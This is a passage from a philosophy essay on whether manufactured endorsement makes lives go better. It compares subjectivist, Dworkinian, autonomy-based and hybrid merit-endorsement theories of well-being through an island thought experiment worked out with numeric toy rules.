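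Kahane replied that if Jack stopped admiring the painting, this would be a psychological effect and not the conclusion of an argument. On a simple subjectivist view, the painting might then lose its value for Jack, but only because his response had changed. Similarly, an islander who read the manual and stopped endorsing her life would lose the benefit of endorsing it, whether or not the manual gave her a good reason to stop.

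A subjectivist could instead build a rule about origins into her theory. Kahane calls this "pure stipulation". He thinks a subjectivist would need the rule to follow from the meaning of words like "good", and he doubts that it could. David Lewis, for example, held that we should judge a thing's value by imagining it vividly, but he did not ask where our response came from. Kahane adds that Jack may not really be a subjectivist if he is inclined to treat the origin of his admiration as evidence against it.

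This criticism is less damaging to someone who thinks it is objectively true that endorsement makes lives better. She can say that only endorsement with an acceptable history does so, and defend this as a substantive claim about what is good for people, not as a definition, though she still has to give reasons for it. Sommers's account also avoids an arbitrary rule, because Jack discounts his admiration by his own standards. But an Engineered islander may not object to her upbringing, and founders who wanted lasting approval would have taught her to approve of that too. To disqualify her endorsement, a critic would need a reason that applies to her even if she doesn't accept it.

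## Can a constitutive view discount manufactured endorsement?

Subjectivists about well-being already refuse to count some attitudes, so we might look to their theory for a reason to discount the Engineered islanders' endorsement. Most subjectivists would say that the woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart won't benefit from marrying him, because she would lose the desire if she knew what the marriage would be like. If they have a good reason to discount her uninformed desire, the same reason might apply to desires formed in the founders' nurseries.

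### Enoch's watch

The philosopher David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists have no good reason to discount even uninformed desires. Sobel, who defends subjectivism against him, quotes his main example. A person who checks the time on her watch can make the watch more reliable by charging the battery. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If whatever the watch showed *made* it that time, a watch with a failing battery would be as accurate as any other, and its owner would no longer have this reason to charge it.

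To idealize people's attitudes is to try to improve them. This makes sense on the evidential view, on which attitudes merely indicate what is good for people. But subjectivists think that attitudes make things good, so they seem to have no reason to improve them. If they count people's actual desires, they have to say that the unhappy marriage is good for the woman. Counting informed desires gives better verdicts, but Enoch thinks the only good reasons for doing so require subjectivists to give up their view.

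One reply Enoch considers is that better verdicts are reason enough to idealize. He grants that the verdicts may be right, but thinks a theory needs more than that in its favour, since we could devise many theories that give the same verdicts. David Lewis appealed instead to ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it fully, and we trust the resulting desire more. Enoch answers that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that subjectivists are in a better position if they admit to revising the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many prominent subjectivists have presented their theories as revisions of this kind, which weakens Enoch's conclusion.

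### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel also thinks that Enoch overlooks the best reason for idealizing. Suppose testers want to find out which ice cream someone likes best. They might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste affects the first spoonful. They don't need any opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer, and they could run the test double-blind. Their precautions help her get right what each flavour tastes like to her, which is not a fact about value.

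Similarly, information shows a person what an option would really be like, and her desire then determines whether the option is good for her. An uninformed desire is a desire for the option as she falsely imagines it. The woman wants a happy marriage to a man who suits her, and she can't have that with her sweetheart. Sobel accepts that she does want to marry him in an ordinary sense, but he thinks an informed desire is more genuinely a desire for its object.

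Enoch also claims that subjectivists should count actual desires by default, because subjectivism is attractive only if it connects a person's good to the person as she is. Griffin's view about the woman with no interest in quantum physics reflects a similar thought. Sobel replies that the pleasure of eating butter pecan ice cream is hardly alien to someone who would love it but has never tried it. People ask locals which restaurants are good because they expect to like things they don't yet want. People also feel alienated from some of their actual desires, as a smoker may hate her craving, so counting every actual desire wouldn't prevent alienation.

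Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, rejects this defence. He still objects that philosophers who think our responses determine what is valuable usually privilege some of our actual responses instead of counting them all. Sobel's concession about the woman leaves room for this objection. If she does want to marry her sweetheart in an ordinary sense, subjectivists have to explain why desires that are more genuinely for their objects have special authority. They can say that if people benefit from getting what they want, it matters whether they get what they had in mind. The woman ends up with a marriage she never had in mind. That seems a good enough reason to correct such mistakes, and it doesn't presuppose that the marriage is good or bad apart from her attitude.

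Subjectivists disagree about how much to correct people's attitudes. Dorsey argues that the core idea of subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, but not the kind of idealization most subjectivists favour. Donald Hubin avoids hypothetical desires by counting only what people actually desire for its own sake. On his approach, if the woman is disappointed in her marriage, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake.

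### What information leaves in place

Sobel's reason for idealizing supports correcting ignorance, so it applies to the islander who approves of communal farming only because her teachers told her that mainlanders go hungry. But it doesn't apply to an Engineered islander who loves the choirs and has no false beliefs about the mainland.

Suppose she receives what Henry Sidgwick called a perfect forecast of another life, "emotional as well as intellectual". She learns exactly what it would be like to live on a farm of her own and never sing. If the nurseries trained her to find silence unbearable, she will correctly foresee that she could not bear it. The workers in *Brave New World* would likewise be right to expect misery in a cold country. Both forecasts are accurate partly because the conditioning worked, so more information can only confirm the preferences it produced.

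The same is true of the ice cream test. The testers don't want a taster who has just brushed her teeth, because toothpaste would keep her from tasting the flavours properly. But they would have no reason to exclude someone whose parents gave her vanilla ice cream with every birthday present. Her childhood doesn't stop her from knowing what vanilla tastes like, even if it explains why she likes it.

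A subjectivist could go further and ask what the islander would want if she had grown up somewhere else. But a childhood among mainland fishermen would give her different tastes from a childhood in a mainland monastery, and both would differ from the Open version. If the subjectivist chooses the upbringing that would teach her to love what is worth loving, Enoch's objection applies in full, because her attitudes would then only track independent value. If the subjectivist chooses some other upbringing, it is unclear why the resulting preferences should determine what is good for this woman, who doesn't have them.

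Anyone's knowledge of the alternatives is also limited. In earlier work, Sobel doubted that a person could have a perfect forecast of all the first kisses she might have, since after the first few she could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anybody. Similarly, an Open islander who has spent a year abroad can no longer experience the island as someone who has never left it. So even the best-informed islanders lack full information, and it would be unreasonable to disqualify the Engineered islanders' endorsement just because they lack it too.

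### Adaptive preferences and irreversible damage

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster distinguished adaptive preferences, such as the fox's, from those that result from deliberately training oneself to want what is available or from manipulation by other people. The Engineered islanders' approval may therefore only resemble an adaptive preference.

This distinction matters for the Engineered island. The founders could keep a ferry at the dock, pay the fare, and still expect nearly everyone to stay because they love island life. The islanders' preferences would not be adaptive in Elster's sense, since a lack of alternatives didn't cause them. So a theory that excludes adaptive preferences could still count all the endorsement the nurseries produced.

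Amartya Sen was more concerned with how deprivation changes people's desires. In a passage quoted in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, he describes destitute people who want only to survive and a domestic servant who hopes for a few hours' rest. They may have "learned to keep their desires in line with their respective predicaments". If we judged how well people are doing only by whether they get what they want, a slave with modest wishes might count as doing well.

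Arneson at first thought idealization could deal with such cases. In 1989 he defined welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. The servant might well want education or a different job if she had time to think and knew how other people lived. But this solution assumes that oppression mainly damages people's thinking, so they would recover their ambitions if they could think clearly. It fails for the woman whose case helped persuade Arneson to abandon subjectivism, because injustice has irreversibly damaged the way she forms preferences.

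Objectivism gives a plausible verdict about the injured woman because her life lacks worthwhile things, whatever she thinks of it. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with the endorsement on the Engineered island if the islanders have excellent music, close friendships and good health. A critic of the island objects to where the islanders' approval came from, and would object even if they had every item on Arneson's list. A constitutive view can accommodate this objection only if it includes a historical condition, which requires endorsement to have arisen in an acceptable way in order to count.

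### Dworkin's demand for genuine endorsement

Dworkin's theory includes such a condition. As Clayton explains, Dworkin holds that when someone comes to identify with a different way of life, the change is genuine only if it results from reflecting on the alternatives and appreciating their comparative merits. Brainwashing fails this test even if the convert is sincere, and very large bribes might fail it too. Clayton thinks the condition could limit the size of government subsidies for worthwhile activities, since excessive subsidies might inhibit people's capacity to deliberate, but he doesn't think it rules out subsidies in principle.

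Most Open islanders meet the condition if they use their year abroad to compare ways of life. On the Steered island, a woman who has read the foreign books and thought about them may meet it, while her neighbour who has never opened one probably doesn't. The Engineered islanders don't meet it, and their week in the hut doesn't help, because the founders chose objections that prevented a fair comparison.

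However, the condition as Clayton states it concerns *changes* in what people identify with, so it doesn't apply to most Engineered islanders, who have loved the choirs since they were small. Dworkin could extend it to people's first attitudes, but then nobody's would pass, because small children don't acquire those attitudes by comparing ways of life. A better version would require only that an adult's *continuing* endorsement rest on some appreciation of the alternatives, however she first came to it. That fits Clayton's remark that the condition calls for an account of liberal education.

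Dworkin can give a reason for his limit on what counts as genuine approval, which *Liberalism and Paternalism* called arbitrary. On his challenge model, the most important part of the challenge people face is to identify for themselves what makes life valuable. If the founders determined in advance what an islander would conclude, she has not met that part of the challenge, whatever she thinks of her upbringing. This reason applies to her even if she doesn't accept it, and Dworkin has independent grounds for the model. But the reason would convince few people who reject the model, such as hedonists, who don't think of living well as a performance.

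The condition also has a harsh consequence when combined with Dworkin's endorsement constraint. Singing was worth 10 units to Ines because she endorsed it. If the nurseries manufactured her endorsement, it isn't genuine, so singing is worth nothing to her, just as it is worth nothing to Ruth, who despises it. Her friendships, and everything else she endorses only because of the nurseries, are also worth nothing to her. It is hard to believe that the founders' methods deprived her of all the benefit of having friends.

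Dworkin's treatment of injustice suggests a milder position. According to Clayton, Dworkin thinks that people with an unjust share of resources face the wrong challenge, and that their lives are usually worse for it but not automatically worthless. Michelangelo, for example, did great work with Medici money. Dworkin could similarly say that manufactured endorsement makes a life worse without cancelling everything good in it. He would then have to let partly genuine endorsement satisfy the constraint, and explain how genuine it has to be.

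### Would the person object?

Dworkin asks whether people have compared ways of life, while other philosophers ask whether people's attitudes are really their own. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner argues that well-being consists in informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. The autonomy requirement excludes satisfaction that results from indoctrination or manipulation. Open islanders meet this requirement and Engineered islanders don't. The Steered case depends on whether the schools left their pupils able to criticize what they learned. But to apply the requirement to a particular pupil, we need to know what makes a value her own.

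In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposes that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also be minimally rational, not be deceiving herself, and not have failed to resist because something inhibited her reflection. This test suits a subjectivist because it relies largely on the person's own attitude towards her past.

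Christman's test can give different results for people with the same upbringing. Two sisters on the Steered island might both love singing. When they learn how one-sided their schooling was, one finds it no worse than most schooling and the other is furious. If each would have reacted the same way as a child, the first sister's love of singing is autonomous and the second's isn't. On the Engineered island, someone who read the manual and was appalled would probably fail the test, but a neighbour who read it calmly and approved might pass.

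Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) offers an argument for taking history into account at all. Ann is a philosopher who, by her own efforts, has become extremely dedicated to her work. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has brainwashers give her values like Ann's without her knowledge. Beth now wholeheartedly approves of working all day. The two women's present attitudes could be the same, yet Ann's dedication seems to be her own in a way that Beth's isn't. Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

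The Engineered islanders resemble Beth, but they had no earlier values for the founders to replace. As infants, they also had little capacity for control to bypass. Mele's explanation fits the later years of their upbringing better. A twelve-year-old can ask why nobody on the island lives alone. If her teachers respond by adjusting her surroundings until she stops asking, they have bypassed her judgment. If a Steered teacher gives a one-sided answer to a child who asks the same question, the child can still think about the answer and possibly reject it.

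Bernard Williams discusses a related test in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which he calls the critical theory test. The test is whether people who accept a justification for an arrangement that gives others power over them would still accept it if they understood how they came to do so. This suits the islanders' approval of their society better than their approval of their own lives. If the founders' descendants still ran the schools, an islander might stop believing that their authority was fair once she learned that they had taught her to believe it, but still be glad of her life with the bees.

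### Learning to accept the manual

Christman's and Williams's tests both depend on how people would react to learning about their upbringing, and the founders could have shaped that reaction. Suppose the manual also tells the nurseries to teach every child that nobody is born with worthwhile tastes and that considerate elders will choose good ones for them. When an islander raised this way reads the manual, she is grateful that the founders took so much trouble. We could ask whether she also accepts what she was taught about elders, but the nurseries trained her to accept that too. The founders will also have produced any further acceptance we ask about.

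Christman could say that this lesson inhibited her reflection, so her failure to object doesn't count. But she may reason well, enjoy an argument and change her mind about many other subjects. The critic needs to show that her reflection is defective on this subject without relying on her failure to condemn the founders.

One way is to find out whether her acceptance depends on what the founders did. Suppose the visitor gives half of the adults the real manual and the other half a forgery, in which the founders picked the songs by lot and locked up children who hummed out of tune. If 95 in 100 accept their upbringing in both groups, the islanders would apparently accept any upbringing, and their acceptance of the real one shouldn't reassure anybody. If 95 in 100 accept the upbringing in the real manual but only 20 in 100 accept the one in the forgery, they are applying some standards for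 how people should raise children. The regress stops because the visitor isn't asking for another layer of approval.

A subjectivist may dislike this solution because it seems to make a person's good depend on a standard she doesn't share, which is what subjectivists want to avoid. An islander who accepts both manuals could say that she doesn't care whether she would have been grateful for a different upbringing, and the critic would still disqualify her endorsement. The critic can reply that the experiment only shows that her acceptance of the manual, which was supposed to make her attitudes her own, doesn't express any standards about upbringing, so nobody is replacing her standards with better ones.

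The founders could still get round the experiment by teaching the children to reject cruel upbringings and accept gentle ones like their own. The islanders could then tell a good upbringing from a bad one, but only by standards the founders gave them. Many people in other countries are in much the same position.

### Everybody has an upbringing

No child chooses her first language, her family or the songs she hears before she can talk. If endorsement counts only when a person chose its causes, nobody's endorsement counts, including the Open islanders'. A historical condition therefore has to exclude the nurseries but not ordinary childhoods.

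The founders' aim of winning approval isn't enough to discount the endorsement, because many parents hope that their children will love what they love, and some work hard at it. Clayton similarly argues that if government subsidies for worthwhile activities prevented people from identifying life's value for themselves, so would private philanthropy with the same purpose. He considers the reply that the law should leave private subsidies alone because improper philanthropy is too difficult to separate from people's ordinary pursuit of their own goals. But that wouldn't make the subsidies morally acceptable. By the same reasoning, a critic can't condemn the founders for trying to influence children's values while excusing parents who do the same at home.

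Dworkin can also draw on a distinction, reported by Clayton, between circumstances that merely help or hinder people in meeting a challenge and *parameters*, which help define the challenge. A courtly and chivalrous life might have been very good in twelfth-century Bohemia but not in Brooklyn today, because the two places set different challenges. Being human is a parameter, as are some of a person's capacities and attachments. A mother tongue and a musical family could be parameters too. They influence which questions a person faces about how to live but leave her to answer them, whereas the founders' nurseries also fixed the answers.

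This suggests that the important feature of an upbringing is how far it lets people's approval depend on what their lives are like. In the figures used earlier, the probability of approval was 0.60 higher on a good Open island than on a bad one, 0.19 higher in the Steered version, and no higher in the Engineered version. Because this dependence comes in degrees, a historical condition could discount endorsement by degree too, and nobody would have to draw a sharp line between schooling and manufacture. It could treat a dogmatic parent like the Steered schools, as weakening a child's endorsement without disqualifying it.

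But some attitudes seem to count in full even though they would have arisen whatever their object was like. Tommy's mother would have loved almost any child she had. Evolution may well have produced parental love because it attaches people to their own children regardless of their merits. Nobody concludes from this that her love for Tommy adds less to her life. A defender of the nurseries could say that Ines's love of singing also counts in full, since she loves it sincerely now, even though the founders could have brought her up to love silence.

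The best reply is that Tommy's mother loves him without claiming that he is better than other children, so her love isn't defective if it doesn't depend on his merits. But when Ines says, after thinking it over, that the island has a good way of life, she is giving a verdict, and she has not really assessed the island if her upbringing would have led her to the same verdict about any way of life. A critic can therefore discount her verdict and still count her love of the choir and her friends.

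How much she loses then depends on which attitude the constitutive view counts. She loses a lot on Dworkin's view, which counts her conviction that her life is good, but little on Hawkins's, because her love and enjoyment are positive responses in their own right. Subjectivists of Sobel's kind have the most difficulty discounting her endorsement, because they don't treat endorsement as a judgment and so can't fault it for failing to respond to the island's merits.

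## Can hybrid views resist manufactured consent?

The Engineered islanders' approval is often called "manufactured consent", although the islanders never authorized the founders' plan. If approval alone made lives good, the founders could make any life good by raising people to approve of it. On a hybrid view they can't, because the merit of the life matters too. But Woodard warns that hybrid theories have little in common, so we need to work out what manufacturing approval achieves under each way of combining merit and endorsement.

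### What the nurseries add

Suppose a fine life has a merit of 8 and a drab life has a merit of 2, and the person living each one barely endorses it (e = 0.2). Now suppose the nurseries raise endorsement to 0.98 and change nothing else.

| Rule | Fine life, before | Fine life, after | Drab life, before | Drab life, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus: g + 2e | 8.4 | 9.96 | 2.4 | 3.96 |
| Joint: g × e | 1.6 | 7.84 | 0.4 | 1.96 |
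| Gate: g if e is at least 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak joint: g × (0.5 + 0.5e) | 4.8 | 7.92 | 1.2 | 1.98 |

On the joint rule, the drab life scores 1.96 once its owner has been engineered to endorse it, which is more than the 1.6 of a fine life that its owner barely endorses. The gate gives the same ranking. By both rules, founders who built a dull settlement and trained people to love it would produce better lives than founders who built an excellent one and let people dislike it. On the bonus rule, manufactured endorsement adds 1.56 to either life. This is always a small gain, but the fine life stays well ahead even if only the people living the drab life are trained to endorse it.

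On the joint, gate and weak joint rules, no amount of training by the founders can raise a life's score above its merit, so the drab life never gets past 2. If we scored lives by endorsement alone, as 10e, the same training would raise the drab life from 2 to 9.8. But the merit limit doesn't remove the reward for manufacturing consent. On the joint rule, the reward is largest for the best lives, since the fine life gains 6.24 and the drab one 1.56.

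It takes very little to stop the drab life from overtaking the fine one. Suppose a share *w* of a life's merit counts whatever the person thinks, and the rest counts in proportion to her endorsement:

score = g × (w + (1 − w)e)

The joint rule sets w, the share of its value that merit keeps without endorsement, at 0, and the weak joint rule sets it at 0.5. With these figures, the drab engineered life ranks higher only if w is below about 0.057, so someone who thinks unendorsed merit keeps even a tenth of its value avoids this result.

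It isn't obvious that we should want to avoid it, though. Woodard quotes an example from Heathwood about rewarding a friend for a favour. She would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and would only mildly enjoy hearing Miles Davis. Even if we suppose that Davis's music is much more worthy of enjoyment, the Madonna ticket is surely the better present. Say the Davis concert has a merit of 8 and she endorses it at 0.2, while the Madonna concert has a merit of 2 and she endorses it fully. The joint rule then gives 1.6 for Davis and 2 for Madonna, but the weak joint rule gives 4.8 and 2, so it wrongly favours the Davis ticket.

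The joint rule gives the right answer about the friend because it puts so much weight on what she cares about, but that same weight lets the nurseries reverse the order of two lives. The relevant difference seems to be that nobody manufactured her love of Madonna, which is a reason to add a historical condition to the hybrid view.

### The harsh verdict

Suppose the condition sets engineered endorsement to zero, however sincere it is. The founders then gain nothing from their nurseries. But the fine life and the drab life now both score 0 on the joint rule and on the gate. The fine life scored higher than that on the joint rule when the person living it barely tolerated it.

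These verdicts are harsh on people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a visitor saves an Engineered islander from drowning, and she has forty more years of good music and close friendships. Under these rules, the rescue did her no good. A doctor who raised the merit of her life from 7 to 8 by curing her arthritis wouldn't benefit her either, because that merit is still multiplied by zero. The founders wronged her, and the theory implies that nobody can now benefit her except by giving her a chance to form an endorsement that counts.

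A defender might answer that the zero measures how much damage the founders did, but that seems to overstate the damage. As Clayton reports, even Dworkin doesn't think that an unjust share of wealth makes a life worthless, so he would have to explain why a manufactured conviction does.

The verdict would also apply well beyond the island. *Liberalism and Paternalism* criticizes Dworkin for overlooking that people's convictions are often fairly unreflective and that the law inevitably helps to shape them. If a historical condition treated such influence as engineering, many ordinary lives would score close to zero on the joint rule.

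The same problem arises for babies, even without any engineering. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) objects that if well-being is life satisfaction, nothing can go better or worse for infants and many animals, because they can't evaluate their lives as a whole. The objection also applies to a hybrid view on which nothing benefits a person without reflective endorsement. A well-fed, much-loved baby on the Open island has an e of 0, and so a score of 0. This suggests that the problem comes from making endorsement necessary, and that the historical condition only extends it to more people.

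Kagan's distinction between how good a life is and how well off the person is could soften the verdict. On this view, the islander's life would be going well, although she would not be well off. Woodard notes that critics may insist that their intuition is about well-being and not some other value that lives can have. In the rescue case, the visitor does seem to have done something good *for the islander*. Kagan may not need the distinction, though, because his theory requires enjoyment of good things, and the islander enjoys the music. She is therefore well off unless he also disqualifies manufactured enjoyment.

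Disqualifying all of her enjoyment would be hard to justify. Robert Adams, who holds that well-being is the enjoyment of what is excellent, suggests that physical pleasure is normally an enjoyment of healthy life, and that healthy life is excellent. The islander didn't need a nursery to like warm water or sleep after a day's harvesting. If a fifth of her attachment to her life comes from such things, the joint rule gives her 1.6 instead of 0, though the gate would still give her 0.

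### Is half credit a satisfactory compromise?

On the weak joint rule, the fine life scores 4 when the islander's endorsement doesn't count. The rescue and the cure for arthritis now both benefit her. Woodard points out that hybrid theories don't have to make both merit and endorsement necessary. He takes their basic commitment to be *holism*, the idea that how much one factor contributes depends on the other, and the weak joint rule satisfies that. His toy example is a theory on which goodness and enjoyment each count for something without the other, and each counts for more when there is more of the other.

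Only one of those two concessions rewards manufactured consent. Letting merit count by itself helps the islanders and gives the founders no new way to raise the score by shaping what people endorse. If endorsement counts by itself, founders could improve a completely worthless life by training people to like it, unless a historical condition ruled this out. The weak joint rule lets merit count by itself but not endorsement, so a life with no merit scores 0 however much someone loves living it.

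But the rule also gives 4 to someone who feels nothing about her fine life, and it gives 4.8 to someone who barely endorses hers. If Ines grew up on the Engineered island and loves singing in the choir, it is strange to rank her below a neighbour who barely cares about it. Discounting her endorsement by half would put e at 0.49 and her score at 5.96. A partial discount is defensible if we exclude her verdict on the island but still count her love of the choir and her friends.

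The other difficulty is the choice of 0.5 for w. The fine life scores 8w when its endorsement doesn't count, and the nurseries add 6.24 × (1 − w) if engineered endorsement does count. These figures are 4 and 3.12 when w is 0.5, and 6.4 and about 1.25 when w is 0.8. Raising w therefore treats the islanders better and rewards the founders less. Nothing about the Engineered island gives us a reason to stop before w reaches 1, where endorsement makes no difference.

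The reasons to stop come from Heathwood's friend and from Ruth's rejection of her own life. With w at 1, Ruth is exactly as well off as Ines. So half credit is a compromise between what seems right about the Engineered islanders and what seems right about people who formed their attitudes freely. It gives a tolerable answer about both, but is satisfactory only if we can't do better by treating them differently. A single fixed share may also be too crude. *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* (2012) argues that the mathematically simplest way of combining several components fails, and favours a more complicated structure, the Discount/Inflation Theory.

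Under conditional objectivism, the view in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, a good benefits anyone who wouldn't rationally reject it. This is even more favorable to the islanders. If we ignore an islander's approval, we treat her as having no view of her life, not as rejecting it, so her fine life keeps its full value of 8.

Conditional objectivism copes better with founders who manufacture contempt. Suppose the nurseries taught children to despise their own friendships. On the joint rule, those friendships would be worth nothing to them. Adding a historical condition wouldn't help, because setting the contempt aside would still leave no endorsement to multiply by. Conditional objectivism disregards a rejection that is based on an unreflectively accepted prejudice, so the friendships would still benefit the children. But it wouldn't protect them if the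 training did permanent damage. If a woman was well informed, thought clearly and still despised her friends, her rejection would count as rational by the view's procedural standard, and the founders would have deprived her of the good of friendship.

### What debunking costs each view

So far we have known the merit of each life. Suppose instead that a visitor has to estimate it and starts, as before, by thinking 8 and 2 equally likely. She meets a typical islander and finds that the islander's endorsement is 0.98.

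On the Open island, the survey raises the expected merit from 5 to 6.5. Under the joint rule, she multiplies this by 0.98 and expects the islander's life to be worth 6.37. On the Engineered island, the manual means the survey is no longer evidence of merit, so the expected merit stays at 5 and she expects the life to be worth 4.9. Debunking has removed only the 1.47 that depended on endorsement as evidence.

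The table repeats the calculation for the other views. A life's score is its merit alone under the evidential view and 10e under the pure constitutive view. The last column adds the condition that sets engineered endorsement to zero.

| View | Open island | Engineered island, after debunking | Engineered island, endorsement also disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus | 8.46 | 6.96 | 5 |
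| Joint | 6.37 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Gate | 6.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Weak joint | 6.44 | 4.95 | 2.5 |
| Pure constitutive | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 |

Since the scales are invented, only comparisons within a row mean anything. The evidential view and the joint rule each lose about 23% of their estimates to debunking. Endorsement matters to the joint rule beyond its role as evidence, but this doesn't reduce the loss, because the rule multiplies the merit the visitor expects by endorsement. A given proportional fall in expected merit therefore produces the same proportional fall in the total. The bonus rule loses less, about 18%, because its 1.96 points for endorsement don't depend on merit.

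Debunking an endorsement does not undermine the pure constitutive view, because that view does not treat endorsement as evidence. Economics offers a similar contrast. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists stopped treating preference satisfaction as merely a reliable sign of well-being and came to think that well-being consists in it. John Harsanyi, for instance, held that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants and preferences. An advertiser who creates a want distorts a measurement on the earlier view, but on the later view he changes what the economist was trying to measure, so there is no error to expose.

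That immunity isn't much of an advantage. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* objects that, if well-being is just life satisfaction, people can settle how well their lives are going for any reason and at any time. Founders could settle it for them in the same way. The pure constitutive view can avoid this only by disqualifying the endorsement, which leaves it nothing else to count, so its score drops from 9.8 to 0. By contrast, the evidential view's score drops by 1.5 when the visitor reads the manual, and adding a historical condition doesn't change it further.

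### Does endorsement do any work?

A critic may say that any resistance hybrid views offer comes from the objective half or from the historical condition. The founders manufacture endorsement, so a theory that counts endorsement lets them influence how a life scores. On a purely objective theory, the fine life scores 8 and the drab one 2 whatever happens in the nurseries.

We can test the critic's claim by removing first merit and then endorsement from a hybrid view. Woodard's use of "hybrid" includes theories that combine two attitudes and leave out merit. He describes one of Hawkins's, which combines a person's informed preferences with how she feels. Her feelings take priority if she feels so bad that her mood distorts her judgment, and otherwise her informed preferences do. A contented Engineered islander doesn't feel that bad, so the theory goes by her preferences, which the nurseries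 produced. Combining two attitudes therefore doesn't protect the theory from manufactured consent. Woodard also imagines a theory on which knowledge and virtue each have some value and have enormous value together. That theory gives endorsement no role, so nurseries that produced only approval couldn't make anyone better off by its standard. The critic seems to be right that the limit on manufacture comes from merit.

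The historical condition couldn't replace merit, however. Hawkins argues in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that Sumner's requirement of autonomy can't correct poor values, because it concentrates on their social origins. Someone on the Open island might come to love a drab life without anyone manipulating her. Her life would score 9.8 on a pure constitutive view with a historical condition, but 1.96 on the joint rule. A hybrid view can use the historical condition to assess how people came by their attitudes, and merit to assess the objects of those attitudes.

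Endorsement protects against a different danger, which is that founders may force a good life on people who don't want it. If e stays at 0.2, a purely objective theory still gives that life 8, whereas the joint rule gives it 1.6 and the weak joint rule 4.8. Intropi describes how force can reduce endorsement further. A ban on cigarettes could make smoking more attractive, and people who resent the law may want to break it in protest. The nurseries raise people who feel no resentment, so the protection there has to come from merit.

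The remaining case is the founders who manufacture approval of a life that really is fine. The life has plenty of merit, so merit gives no grounds for complaint. But on a hybrid view with a historical condition, the islanders lack an endorsement that counts, which the Open islanders have. Under the weak joint rule, the Open islanders' life scores 7.92 and the manufactured one scores 4.

The critic can try to match this without mentioning endorsement. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* contrasts Arneson's account of autonomy with Joseph Raz's, which requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. None of these is an attitude towards one's own life. An objectivist who counted Raz's kind of autonomy as a good could say that the Engineered islanders lack independence, and so are worse off than the Open islanders. This would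 work as well as a hybrid view if the only aim were to condemn the nurseries.

The objective list would not distinguish Ruth from Ines on the Open island. Both have the abilities, the options and the independence, and their lives have equal merit, but Ruth rejects hers. Anyone who thinks this makes Ruth worse off needs a theory that counts endorsement, which leaves the theory somewhat exposed to manufactured endorsement. Someone who thinks the two women are equally well off can use the objective list and avoid that exposure.

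### Judging merit with shaped values

Every hybrid rule needs someone to supply a figure for merit. Woodard observes that the worry about how we could discover which things have objective value gives us no reason to prefer a hybrid theory to a purely objective one, because both rely on such value. He says one attraction of objective theories is that we can tailor them to fit our firmest convictions about what is good for people. If the Engineered islanders did this, they would put choral singing at the top of the list.

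Suppose their way of life has a merit of 2, but the nurseries have taught them that it is 8. An islander who accepts the joint rule will calculate that her life is worth 7.84, when it is in fact worth 1.96. Merit still limits what manufactured endorsement can add, since her life is no better than before, but this limit doesn't help her notice that anything is wrong. In practice, the founders can get around a hybrid theory by shaping both the islanders' endorsement and the standard by which they judge merit.

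A visitor doesn't share the islanders' upbringing, but her own may have shaped her judgment of merit. If she decides she can't trust that judgment at all, she is back to thinking 8 and 2 equally likely. Her estimate for an Engineered islander is then 4.9 on either island, which is 2.94 points too high for the drab island and 2.94 too low for the fine one. This doesn't make the hybrid view false, but she can't use it to tell which founders did better.

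She can judge alongside others. Suppose three assessors from very different countries study the island, and each is twice as likely to call its way of life fine if its merit is 8 as if its merit is 2. If they reach their verdicts independently and all call it fine, even odds that the merit is 8 rather than 2 become 8 to 1. The expected merit rises to about 7.3, and the expected score under the joint rule to about 7.2. If they all learned what a good life is from the same book, the second and third verdicts may add no evidence. In that case the odds would be only 2 to 1, for an expected merit of 6 and an expected score of 5.88.

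Agreement among assessors is the best evidence of merit when their upbringings would have led them to disagree. A monk and a shopkeeper who both think well of the island's friendships provide better evidence than two choirmasters who think well of its choirs. But using assessors from different countries can't correct for an influence that reached all of them. For example, if evolution made nearly everyone like company, the assessors' agreement about the island's friendships would be weak evidence of the friendships' merit.

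## What each view advises people who can shape future endorsement

The visitor judges an island that already exists, but the founders had to choose one before there was anyone to ask about it. Suppose they were deciding between Choir Island, where people sing for much of the week, and Quiet Island, where people seldom speak. Their nurseries could raise children to love either way of life. On each island, 95% of the adults would endorse their own way of life and think the other dreadful.

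### Two futures that endorse themselves

The founders can't decide which island to settle by endorsement alone. If they count only what people think of their own way of life, the islands tie. If they also count what each population thinks of the other island, the singers rank Choir Island first and the quiet people rank Quiet Island first. The founders could wait and ask whoever turns up, but their choice of island would determine whom they ask and therefore which answer they get.

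Someone who thinks endorsement is all that makes a life good can accept the tie and tell the founders to toss a coin. But many other futures would also tie. An island of people who counted blades of grass would tie with both if the nurseries could persuade 95% of adults to endorse counting. If the nurseries could persuade slightly more adults to endorse counting than singing, say 97%, then on this view the founders should choose the island of people who count grass.

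On the evidential view, the founders should compare the islands in other ways, because approval that the nurseries would produce in any case is no evidence for either. They also have a reason not to manufacture approval, since later generations may need approval as a guide. Suppose singing and silence each have a merit of either 8 or 2, with equal probability and independently of each other. The founders start with singing, and their grandchildren can switch to silence if a survey goes badly.

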